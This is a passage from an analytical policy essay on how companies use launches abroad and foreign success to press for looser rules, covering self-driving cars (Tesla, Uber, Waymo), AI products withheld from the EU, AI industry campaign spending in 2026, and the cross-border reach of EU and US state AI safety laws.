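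The written rule is the same as before, but Tesla no longer has to follow all of it in the countries that have approved the system. The exemption procedure existed before Tesla applied, and a regulator that uses it after its own tests is not necessarily weakening the rules. The vote could lead to changes in the written rule, because if the EU grants the exemption, the law requires the Commission to start adapting it, in this case by proposing amendments to Regulation 171. ETSC therefore regards the vote, which a committee will hold in private, as a decision on the future of assisted driving in Europe.

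Tesla's case clearly meets the first four parts of the five-part test. On a narrow reading, the fifth can't be judged until after the vote and the amendments. The cause is also uncertain. The UN was already preparing a broader version of Regulation 171 before the Dutch decision, although ETSC thinks Tesla's system goes beyond that version too. American driving gave Tesla a product to demonstrate and owners something to demand, but RDW based its approval on European tests, and Germany and France moved only after the product changed. Greece is the main evidence that the American figures directly persuaded a government.

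### Uber's test cars in Arizona

Ten years earlier, Uber had also taken self-driving cars to a place with looser rules. In December 2016, Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without the permit California required for testing. It argued it did not need one because an employee sat behind the wheel. A week later, California's motor vehicle department cancelled the 16 cars' registrations, and the next day Uber loaded them onto trucks bound for Arizona. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, welcomed the cars and mocked California for its bureaucracy.

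At first, Uber used another state's looser rules to pressure California, but California kept its permit rule, and in March 2017 Uber applied for a permit and got one. It kept a larger test fleet in Arizona, which required no special permit and little information.

On the night of 18 March 2018 one of the cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but never identified her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was in control, and the employee at the wheel was watching a television programme on her phone. The board blamed the employee's inattention first, but also criticised Uber's safety practices and Arizona's weak oversight.

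Ducey suspended Uber's tests in Arizona eight days after the crash. The company let its California permit lapse and closed its Arizona operation in May. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the employee pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Uber resumed limited tests in Pittsburgh at the end of 2018 and sold its self-driving business two years later.

Herzberg's death did much more damage to the company than to the movement for looser rules. In March 2017, California had published draft rules for testing cars with no one in the driver's seat. It approved them three weeks before the crash and let them take effect two weeks after it. A federal bill to ease the rules for self-driving cars failed in the Senate in 2018, but several senators had objected to it before the crash.

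### Waymo's crash rate

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, carries paying passengers with nobody behind the wheel. It started in the Phoenix area, expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles and other cities, and uses its record there to argue for entry to new ones. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which found that its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

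Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, explain the method in a study of the first 56.7 million miles. To calculate Waymo's crash rate, they counted every crash involving a Waymo in which someone reported an injury, whoever was at fault. Federal rules require the company to report these crashes. They calculated the rate for human drivers from police crash records in the same cities and estimates of how far ordinary cars had travelled there. They gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, since downtown streets have more crashes per mile than quiet suburbs. They also raised the rate for human drivers to allow for injuries never reported to the police.

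The mileage is large enough that chance is no longer an important objection. If human drivers had four injury crashes per million miles on the same streets, they would have had 1,080 over 270 million miles, and an 82 per cent reduction would leave about 194.

The comparison with human drivers is still open to doubt because the estimate of unreported injuries is uncertain and the human group includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. Including them is right for a city that wants to know what would happen if robotaxis replaced average drivers, but the result does not show that Waymo drives better than a sober person in a new car. Waymo does the analysis itself, but outsiders can check much of it because the company publishes its crash data and the federal government publishes the reports.

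Deaths are still too rare for a firm conclusion. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they killed people less often than American drivers did. Waymo has almost reached that distance, but its cars have been involved in fatal crashes, so it would need to drive further. In one of those crashes, in San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo.

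### New York, Boston and the California freeways

A strong record elsewhere has not been enough to win approval for driverless cars in New York. State law requires a person at the wheel, and in August 2025 New York City let Waymo test up to eight cars on that condition. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing commercial robotaxis outside the city, but withdrew the plan the next month because it lacked support in the legislature. In 2025 Boston city councillors considered an ordinance that would require a human safety operator in every self-driving car. The Teamsters union, which represents many professional drivers, supported the requirement.

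Much of the opposition in both places was about drivers' jobs, so a legislator could accept every figure Waymo has published and still vote no. In the condition H > L + C, Waymo's data reduce the part of H that comes from crashes and raise L, the benefit people lose, but taxi drivers who fear for their income make it politically harder to drop the rule.

California had already allowed Waymo to operate there, but on 11 November 2026 it barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. The ban came after several cars entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. It suspended driverless freeway trips nationwide but continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according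 to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

The freeway incidents would not have changed the injury rate, because they injured nobody. They could still have been an early sign of serious danger, since a car that misreads a road closure may hit a worker. A good injury rate on city streets also doesn't show how the cars behave on freeways, where speeds are higher and the mistakes are different.

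### Counting by the mile

A crash rate per mile avoids the selection effect that makes testimonials misleading, because a car company that must report every crash and every mile cannot leave out the bad outcomes. The rate also becomes more precise as the cars drive more, whereas collecting more testimonials does not remove their bias.

Differences in where, when and by whom the cars are driven can still skew comparisons of crash rates. Waymo can reduce this problem because it knows exactly which streets its cars use and controls all the driving. Tesla's owners decide when to use the system, so its comparison is weaker even though it covers far more miles. Crash rates also reflect past software, so if a company changes the program every few weeks, a regulator has to decide how far the old results apply to the new version.

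A single crash can still be meaningful statistical evidence. Uber's cars had driven roughly 3 million miles when one of them killed Herzberg. American drivers were then killing about one person for every 90 million miles, so cars as safe as human drivers would have had about a 3 per cent chance of a death by that point. People who saw the police video and concluded that something was wrong with the cars may have had better reason than they knew. A pleasant ride through Austin provides almost no evidence about safety, because even a dangerous car completes most journeys safely.

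Customers who already want a system approved can also cite its mileage figures to regulators as proof that it is safe. Tesla owners in Norway told their regulators that the system could cut accidents by up to 90 per cent. Mundal told several of them that the figures were Tesla's own and hard to match with official accident statistics. Dudley Curtis, a spokesman for ETSC, suggested that Tesla give its data to a university and let a qualified researcher verify them before making safety claims.

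## General-purpose AI models: the record so far

Companies that make general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, have less reason than Tesla to launch abroad first. Tesla needed a regulator's approval before it could sell its driving system in Europe, but these companies can release their models there without prior approval. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, does require them to document their models and test the most capable ones for serious risks. Some companies have still kept AI products out of Europe, mainly because of privacy and competition law, and politicians on both sides of the Atlantic have cited foreign progress in AI as a reason to loosen safety rules. So far, no case seems to combine offshore deployment with later political pressure at home.

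### AI products that reached Europe late

In July 2024 Meta announced that it would release a Llama model that could handle images, audio and video as well as text, but not in the EU. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) quotes the company's reason, "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". The obstacle was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Meta wanted to train its models on public posts by European users of Facebook and Instagram, and had sent them more than 2 billion notices explaining how to opt out. In June regulators had ordered it to pause, and a couple of weeks later sent it dozens of questions.

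Meta planned to launch the model in Britain, even though Britain's privacy law is nearly identical to the EU's. Meta complained that EU regulators took much longer to interpret the law. It planned to release the model for anyone to download under an open licence, but European companies could not have used it, and companies elsewhere might have been unable to offer Europeans products built on it. The Decoder reports that Meta's AI assistant would also be unavailable in the EU at first.

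Apple had made a similar announcement the month before about Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its phones and computers. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires large technology companies to open their products to rivals, and said that doing so could endanger users' privacy and security. The features reached European iPhones in spring 2025. Google had launched its Bard chatbot in about 180 countries in May 2023 but did not bring it to the EU until July, after the Irish privacy regulator complained that it had received too little information about the chatbot.

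At least one company has argued for changing the rules by citing a product that Europe would miss out on. In August 2024 Mark Zuckerberg and Daniel Ek, then the heads of Meta and Spotify, wrote that regulatory uncertainty would deny European organisations the newest open models, and called for clearer and more consistent rules. Meta had not yet released the new Llama model anywhere, so they could not cite results from its use elsewhere. They argued from what Europe stood to lose, as Sam Altman had the year before when he threatened to leave Europe.

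Meta resumed training on Europeans' posts in 2025, after the EU's privacy authorities published a joint opinion on how the GDPR applies to AI models. The law itself had not changed. The authorities may have felt pressure to settle the matter, but they may also have needed the time to answer a new legal question. Meta also made two arguments that did not depend on how well a product had done abroad: Google and OpenAI were already training on European data, and a model trained without that data would not reflect how Europeans speak and live.

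### Plans for lightly regulated zones

In 2023 Donald Trump, then a candidate for president, proposed building up to ten "freedom cities" on federal land. By early 2025 campaigners, some of them connected with Próspera in Honduras, were drafting a bill to exempt such cities from some federal regulations. Technology investors were also promoting Greenland as a site for a lightly regulated city that could include an AI centre. In spring 2025 both ideas were still limited to meetings and draft laws. Próspera is already operating but is best known for experimental medicine.

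A zone would help a chatbot developer less than a gene therapy developer. Patients have to travel to the clinic, but a company can serve an online model to people almost anywhere. If it already has millions of users in lightly regulated countries, a new city of a few thousand people would add little to the evidence it can show. A zone might be more useful for things that need land, such as data centres, or for robots and driverless vehicles.

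Companies can already test AI systems under a regulator's supervision in the EU's "regulatory sandboxes", as an alternative to launching offshore. The European Commission plans to open one for the whole bloc from 2028. A sandbox lets the home regulator see results directly, which it cannot do when a company launches offshore.

### Why the EU postponed its high-risk duties

The AI Act's high-risk duties apply to systems used for purposes such as hiring, lending and medical diagnosis. Their developers must control the quality of their data, keep records and make sure people can oversee the system. Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, and the rest a year later. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment to the act, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, according to The National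 Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It also banned apps that create fake nude images of people.

The duties on developers of general-purpose models already applied when the Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025. The delay gave more time to a company building a hiring tool on such a model, but not to the model's developer. The proposal did give existing generative AI systems a six-month grace period to start marking their output as artificial.

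The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) gives practical reasons for the change. Member states were slow to name the authorities that would enforce the act. The technical standards that explain how companies can comply were also late, which would make compliance more expensive and slow innovation. The memorandum does not mention products missing from Europe.

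Industry groups focused on the timetable too. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, reports that telecommunications companies wanted the duties to start a full year after the standards were ready. CCIA Europe, a trade group whose members include Apple, Google and Meta, asked for fixed dates and a longer grace period for marking AI output.

Late standards are a good reason to delay duties that depend on them, but they do not explain two other changes the Commission proposed. One would end companies' duty to teach their staff about AI. The other would end the requirement to register systems that are used in high-risk areas but that companies themselves judge to be low-risk. The EU's privacy authorities accepted the general aim of fixing practical problems but opposed both changes. Cost is a more likely explanation for the proposal to end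 the training duty. The Commission estimated that its amendments would save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs, more than half of it from ending that duty. It did not carry out a separate impact assessment, arguing that the changes were technical.

Part of the case for the Omnibus rested on comparison with other countries. Mario Draghi warned in his 2024 report on the European economy that heavy regulation could hold back EU companies "compared to other blocs". When the Commission published its proposal, the economy commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, said that Europe could not accept the consequences of "failing to keep up", in remarks that Mondaq reproduces. This argument concerns Europe's economy as a whole and doesn't depend on any particular AI product having worked well elsewhere.

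American pressure may also have played a part. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, reports that the Trump administration had lobbied against putting the AI Act into effect. In February 2025 Trump also signed an order describing plans for tariffs against countries whose digital rules harm American companies. Critics accused the Commission of giving in, which Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, denied. European businesses were pressing for the same thing, and Tech Policy Press cites an analysis by two campaign groups showing that 69 per cent of Commission meetings in 2025 were with business. Some postponement was likely anyway, because the standards would have been late under any American president. Pressure from Washington and business more plausibly affected how much else the Commission tried to remove.

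Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned that the delay gives companies a reason to launch their riskiest systems in Europe before the duties begin. If he is right, many Europeans could depend on systems that have never met the high-risk standards by December 2027. That dependence would make the standards harder to impose, as Uber's popularity did with taxi rules. The launches would be legal in Europe, so the companies would not need to go offshore first.

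### A rival's success as the argument

A company can argue against rules at home by pointing to foreign competitors' success instead of its own success abroad. In 2022 France proposed extending the AI Act to general-purpose models. In late 2023, after ChatGPT and a French competitor, Mistral, had appeared, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them. Cédric O, a co-founder of Mistral and a former French minister, warned that the act "could kill Mistral" if complying cost too much. The three governments wanted companies to regulate themselves so that Europe could compete with foreign developers. The final act nevertheless kept binding duties for general-purpose models.

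The most effective foreign success story so far is that of the Chinese company DeepSeek. In January 2025 it released R1, a model with downloadable weights that came close to the best American ones. Nvidia, which makes the chips used to train AI, suffered record stock market losses. Marc Andreessen, a technology investor and Trump donor, called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. In March OpenAI told the White House that DeepSeek had shown that America's lead was small and shrinking, and in the same submission asked for relief from the hundreds of AI bills before state legislatures.

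DeepSeek's R1 was good evidence that China was catching up, but it did not show that safety rules had slowed American companies. In early 2025 the United States had few binding safety rules for AI models, while China required companies to pass a government review before offering a chatbot to the public. If regulation had made the difference, DeepSeek should have been at a disadvantage.

A foreign model with downloadable weights can also weaken the case for a rule by making the same harm possible. Suppose a rule keeps an American model off the market for twelve months because criminals could use it to write malicious software. If a foreign company publishes an equally capable model after three months, criminals can use that one for the other nine. If the harm would have been spread evenly over the year, the rule prevents only a quarter of it, and H, the harm the government believes the rule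 prevents, should fall accordingly. This applies only to harm that the foreign model can also cause. A rule that stops hospitals from using a faulty American model protects their patients as well as before.

DeepSeek had less influence on American rules than its fame might suggest. In July 2024 the Republican Party promised to repeal Joe Biden's order on AI, which required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Donald Trump cancelled the order on 20 January 2025, the same day DeepSeek released its R1 model and a week before Nvidia's shares crashed. DeepSeek could not have been the cause, because the party had made its promise six months earlier.

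Supporters of looser rules then tried to block state AI laws through Congress. Colorado governor Jared Polis backed the idea even though he had signed one of the main state laws in 2024. The Senate rejected the proposal 99 to 1 in July 2025, and a second attempt later that year also failed. Trump cited America's general lead over China as a reason to put off the 2026 order on testing powerful models, but he did not point to a product that a rule had kept out of the United States.

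### Leading the Future

Andreessen is also one of the main donors to Leading the Future, the AI industry's campaign fund. The fund launched in August 2025 with $100 million in backing to support friendly candidates from both parties and oppose those it saw as holding the industry back (Fortune, 2025). It wants a single national AI law that would override state laws. According to Citation Needed, it shares a strategist with the crypto fund Fairshake, whose methods it copied.

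The largest donors were Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. By April 2026 the fund claimed that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The network's election committees accounted for $75.1 million by the middle of the year. The larger total also includes money raised by an affiliated non-profit that does not have to name its donors.

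A rival network called Public First (not the consultancy that worked with Uber) supports candidates who want stricter rules. Much of its money comes from Anthropic, though the company barred its donation from being spent on elections. AI companies and their leading donors gave more than $180 million across both sides ahead of the 2026 elections, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026).

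Like Fairshake, Leading the Future often advertised on other subjects. In Texas it praised the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior", a reference to Trump's political movement. In Utah it told voters that the Democrat Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA" (Koltai, 2026, *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*). The closest the Texas advertisement came to discussing AI was a mention of investing in technology to "defeat China" (The Texas Tribune, 2026). Neither advertisement described an AI product that was unavailable to Americans or one that had done well abroad.

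CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reports that by the end of June, 25 of the 28 candidates the fund supported had won their primaries, one had lost and two had yet to face voters. The results were much worse in November. The fund spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, and she lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". The fund finished with just over $20 million left, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

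Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an article for the AI policy publication Transformer, judged that the industry's funds had failed and that members of Congress would now fear them less. Hashim calls South Carolina the only competitive race that Leading the Future entered, but Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, counts two more, for House seats in Montana and North Carolina. The fund's candidates lost those as well.

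### Whether crypto's methods fail for AI

Kelsey Piper predicted this failure before the primaries were over. In *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, Piper (2026) argues that Fairshake's threats worked because most voters pay little attention to crypto, so politicians lost few votes by giving in to the industry. Piper thinks AI is different because Americans increasingly care about it, so a candidate the industry attacks may gain from the publicity.

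Her example was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who helped write the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent about $8 million opposing Bores, while groups that favour stricter rules spent $19 million supporting him. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the pro-regulation group Encode AI, said that Bores had been polling in single digits before the fund got involved.

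Bores lost the day after Piper's article appeared, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Lasher promised to pursue the same AI rules and told both sides' donors not to expect any influence. The fund had opposed Bores but did not get a friendlier candidate. It may not have affected the result at all, since Lasher was the favourite and had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor.

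The fund's 25 primary wins are weaker evidence against Piper than they seem, because it mostly supported people who were likely to win anyway. If each of the 26 candidates whose primaries were over had started with a 95 per cent chance of winning, there would have been about a 62 per cent chance of at least 25 wins without the fund's help. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) found the same pattern in Fairshake's results. Fairshake claimed a success rate of about 92 per cent in 2026. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

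Leading the Future's behaviour fits Piper's argument better than its win rate does. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated shortly before the November election that only 5 per cent of the AI funds' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the funds had noticed how unpopular AI had become. In October, Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

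Other evidence suggests that AI was not the main reason for the fund's losses. In a poll of more than 6,000 people that Rogelberg cites, AI had risen faster than any other issue but ranked only 29th out of 39 issues. In a November exit poll, 56 per cent of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, but data centres also raise local worries about electricity bills and water. Hashim doubts that AI decided many votes outside local races and ballot measures.

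Party mattered more. Democrats gained more than forty House seats, which Gage points out makes the effect of the money hard to isolate. Public First supported candidates from both parties who wanted stricter AI rules. The Democrats it supported won and most of the Republicans lost, which suggests voters weren't choosing mainly on AI.

Crypto's own results also count against Piper's explanation. The industry spent $64 million in 2026 to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won. Few voters had started to care about crypto in the meantime, so a method that depends on their indifference should still have worked. The simplest explanation is that neither industry's money could outweigh a large swing towards the Democrats. Piper may still be right about a more ordinary year, and Leading the Future says 2028 will be the real test.

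A campaign fund can also succeed without winning elections if it frightens legislators into dropping a bill. Such successes attract much less attention than an election, as do changes that weaken a bill. Before the RAISE Act became law, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, persuaded legislators to weaken its reporting requirements and cut its penalties, which brought it closer to California's law. This gave the industry much of what it wanted, and Leading the Future supported the final version. CNBC's account doesn't show whether the fund's money influenced Hochul.

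### Where the cases fall short of the five-part test

Each of the three foreign arguments meets some parts of the test.

| Part of the test | Products withheld from the EU | The EU's high-risk duties | Chinese models and American rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A home rule blocked the product | Yes, but a privacy or competition rule | The duties had not started | No, Americans could download R1 at once |
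| The company deployed it offshore | Yes, in Apple's and Google's cases | The argument did not rest on a launch | A foreign rival launched its own product |
| Results were visible at home | Yes, once the products were in use elsewhere | Only as a general sense that Europe was behind | Yes, within days |
| Someone used them to argue for change | Meta argued from what Europe would miss | Officials cited competitiveness | Yes, OpenAI and others |
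| The rule or its enforcement changed | Meta could resume training, but the law stayed | Yes | Congress left state laws in place |

The postponed EU duties do not cover the products that companies withheld from Europe. A company would come closer to following the full route if it kept a model out of the EU because of the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, then used the model's success elsewhere to argue against those duties.

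The campaign fund Leading the Future has applied domestic political pressure without any offshore launch. The state laws it has fought mostly require companies to publish safety plans and report incidents, which developers can do without delaying a product. Hashim expects the new Congress to pass a law in early 2027 that requires testing and approval of the most powerful models, though Trump would still have to sign it. A developer waiting for approval under such a law would have a reason to launch abroad first, and the fund could then publicise the results at home.

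## How far AI safety laws reach beyond borders

A developer that has to wait for approval at home gains little by launching abroad if the home law also applies there. A law's extraterritorial reach is how far it binds companies or conduct outside the territory of the body that made it. The EU, California, New York and Illinois all have laws on the most advanced AI models, and each law sets different limits on its reach. None of the four would stop a company from launching a model in another country and then promoting the launch's success to Californians and Europeans.

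### What triggers each law

The EU AI Act's *Article 2* applies the act's duties to any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Training a model in Europe does not by itself trigger those duties, because the act excludes research, testing and development before release.

The act goes further for AI systems, meaning finished products such as a hiring tool. It covers foreign suppliers and users of a system if anyone uses its output in the EU, so it would apply to an employer in country B that uses such a tool to rank job applicants for its Paris office. This clause does not mention general-purpose models, so a model's developer takes on no duties merely because someone in the EU uses an answer the model gave in B.

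California's SB 53 has no territorial clause. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, or has started to. These developers must publish a transparency report by the time they "deploy" a new model (make it available to a third party), and must report serious safety incidents within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from their own use of their models.

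Read literally, SB 53 binds a company in B that has never dealt with a Californian, but a court would probably read it more narrowly. California's courts presume that a state law does not govern conduct elsewhere unless the legislature clearly meant it to, and they can hear a case against a foreign company only if it has some connection to the state. Under the dormant Commerce Clause doctrine, the US Constitution also limits a state's power over commerce beyond its borders. These objections would do little to protect a company that designs its models in San Francisco but runs them on servers in B.

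New York copied most of California's duties, but the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that this limit could help the act survive a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause. If ten engineers in Manhattan help build a model, the act covers it even if the company sells it only in B, because it was developed partly in New York. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a model in the state. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

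Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, is the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* limits the duty to file a disclosure statement to companies active "in this State". The duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor, which begin in 2028, have no such limit. A lawyer could argue that legislators left the limit out of those sections because they wanted them to reach further. A court might instead decide that legislators left it out because they assumed an Illinois law would apply only within Illinois.

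| Law | Training there | Company based there | Model on sale there | Output used there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Not enough | Not enough for a developer | Trigger | Trigger for AI systems, not for general-purpose models |
| California SB 53 | Training anywhere counts, read literally | Not required by the text, but makes enforcement much easier | Supply to any third party counts, read literally | Not a trigger |
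| New York RAISE Act | Trigger | Not enough | Trigger | Not a trigger unless the model also operates there |
| Illinois SB 315, filing duty | Trigger | Not enough | Trigger | Not a trigger |
| Illinois SB 315, framework and audit | As in California | As in California | As in California | Not a trigger |

All three state laws also exclude any model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, however capable it is. California's technology department must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the state's definition.

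### A launch confined to country B

Suppose a company based in B with annual revenue of $2 billion trains a model there using three times the threshold amount of computing. It sells access only to customers in B. Six months later it announces that programmers in B who use the model finish their work 30 per cent faster, and newspapers in Los Angeles and Berlin report the figure.

While the company is training the model, it has no duties under the AI Act or the RAISE Act and nothing to file in Illinois. On a literal reading, California's duties do apply during training, and most of Illinois's will from 2028, but neither state could easily enforce them against a company with no staff, property or customers there.

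The launch in B adds one duty, the transparency report, though again only on a literal reading. The AI Act still does not apply to the model, but if a customer in B builds a product on it and uses the results in Europe, the act covers that product. The EU has postponed many of the duties on high-risk products until December 2027.

Announcing a productivity figure that Europeans read does not bring the company under the AI Act, because the figure describes the model and is not the model's output. If the model had written an article for European readers, the company might have to label the text as AI-generated, but could still publish it.

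California and Illinois prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. Both laws define this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or destroying more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human supervision. California would have its best case if the company told Californians that its model could not help anyone build a biological weapon after its own tests had shown that it could, because the statement was aimed at people in the state. The ban would not cover the claim about programmers, even if it were false. It also would not cover true but unrepresentative testimonials, which a campaign against a safety rule is more likely to use.

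If the company had its headquarters in San Francisco, SB 53 would almost certainly apply in full, but it would not prevent the launch. The company could publish its report and launch in B on the same day.

### A model that the company keeps for itself

A company can show what a model does without selling it. For example, the company in B might use its model only in its own laboratories to design a better battery, then announce the battery. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) examined how European, Californian and New York laws and a US federal bill treat internal use. They found three gaps: unclear scope, assessments that do not keep up with changing systems, and regulators' lack of information.

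All three state laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a model that stays inside the company needs no public transparency report. Large developers must still address internal use in their safety frameworks and send the state confidential summaries of its risks, normally every three months. The framework must also describe how the company reviews those risks before using a model "extensively" internally. Kwon and Casper point out that neither California nor New York defines "extensively", and Illinois later adopted the same wording. For the company in B, these duties depend on the same literal reading as before. New York's duties would apply only if the company developed or ran the model partly in the state.

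The AI Act covers a company that puts an AI system into service for its own use in the EU. A company that used its system only in B would stay outside the act, but the act's rules for AI systems would apply if it opened an office in Dublin where staff used the system for everyday work. It is less clear whether the duties on general-purpose models would also apply, because the act ties them to placing a model on the market.

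Kwon and Casper suggest that Recital 97, part of the act's explanatory preamble, could close this gap. It treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to serving customers and do not affect people's rights, but not for models posing systemic risk, which should always meet the relevant duties. Recitals guide judges but do not create duties, so a company could still contest this reading in court.

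The other two gaps matter even when a law clearly applies. The company might assess its model in January, then retrain it daily on its own data and connect it to more of its computers. Each change may be too small to count as material by the company's own criteria, yet by March the system could be very different from the one assessed. The regulator would not know, because it receives summaries rather than the underlying test results. It may not even know the system exists. New York's disclosure statements identify the developers but not the models they use internally.

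These problems are worse when the computers are in B. Employees are the most likely source of information about internal use, and SB 53 protects staff who report dangers. But an engineer in B who is considering reporting to California officials could not be sure that a local court would enforce that protection.

The audits that Illinois legislators approved after the paper appeared address part of the criticism. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents and no financial interest in the company. But the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and its own framework, which is a narrower question than whether the model is safe.

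Legislators have reason for their caution, because a company that uses a model to write its software is doing ordinary work and research at the same time. Kwon and Casper warn that a badly drawn line could discourage useful experiments or leave loopholes that companies can exploit.

### Downloadable weights

Suppose the company publishes the model's weights on a website in B. SB 53 counts letting third parties copy a model as deploying it, so on a literal reading the company must publish a transparency report. Under New York's law, the model would be "operating" partly in the state as soon as someone in Buffalo ran a copy, even if the company had never done business there.

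The AI Act would probably apply too. Recital 97 lists direct download among the ways of placing a model on the market, and distributing a model for free can count as doing so. Article 2's exemption for many AI systems with open-source licences is worded for systems, not general-purpose models. But the company might forbid Europeans to use the model and argue that it never supplied the European market.

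Enforcement is the bigger problem. Courts generally refuse to collect another country's fines, so California may be unable to collect a penalty from a company with no assets there. If 50,000 people had downloaded the weights before the regulator acted, the company could not delete their copies even if it paid the fine, and any one of them could publish the weights again. The state laws place their duties on whoever trained the model, so someone who only runs a copy in Los Angeles does not violate those laws.

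The AI Act gives regulators somewhat more power, because it also places duties on organisations in the EU that use AI systems. An inspector could not reach the developer in B, but could visit a hospital in Lyon that used the model to diagnose patients. Such inspections would not stop a criminal from using the same model at home.

Publishing the weights also shortens the two-step route. The patients in the scanning example had to fly to B, but Californians can download a model the day it is released. They then become domestic users with something to lose, like Uber's passengers, and a legislature that wanted to enforce a ban would have to act against its own voters.

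### Getty Images v Stability AI

A British copyright case has tested whether a company can escape its home country's law by training a model abroad. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London in 2023 for training the image generator Stable Diffusion on millions of Getty's photographs without permission. Getty dropped its claim about the training during the 2025 trial because it had no evidence that any of the training took place in Britain.

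Getty kept a claim based on import. British law forbids importing an infringing copy, and a foreign-made article can count as one if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. In November 2025 the High Court accepted that a model could be an "article" despite being intangible, but it held that Stable Diffusion's weights were not an infringing copy because they did not store Getty's pictures. Getty won only a narrow trade mark claim, over early versions that generated images containing its watermarks.

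That is still the latest ruling. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* describes Getty's November 2026 appeal to the Court of Appeal. If Getty wins, companies could be liable for offering a model in Britain because of how they trained it elsewhere.

The case concerns copyright, and its result depends partly on the word "copy", which AI safety laws do not use. It still shows that a law's reach depends on which activity it regulates. Stability AI avoided the rule about training by training abroad, but not the rule about what British customers saw. The EU may draw a similar distinction. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini model's responses infringe copyright. A safety law that required tests only before training would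 be as easy to avoid as the British rule on copying, whereas one that required tests before a model went on sale would apply wherever the developer had trained it.

### American controls on exports and chips

Unlike most safety laws, export controls restrict products leaving the country. They can also continue to apply after a product has left. For example, an American chip may still need a licence when a data centre in Malaysia resells it, even if neither the buyer nor the seller is American.

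On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice, although the president's June order on testing models disclaimed any licensing requirement.

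The power to refuse export licences could block offshore deployment, the first step of the route. If an American developer could not release a model at home, it might want to copy the weights to servers in another country and sell access there. The US government could treat the transfer as an export and refuse a licence. None of the four safety laws gives a regulator that power over a foreign launch.

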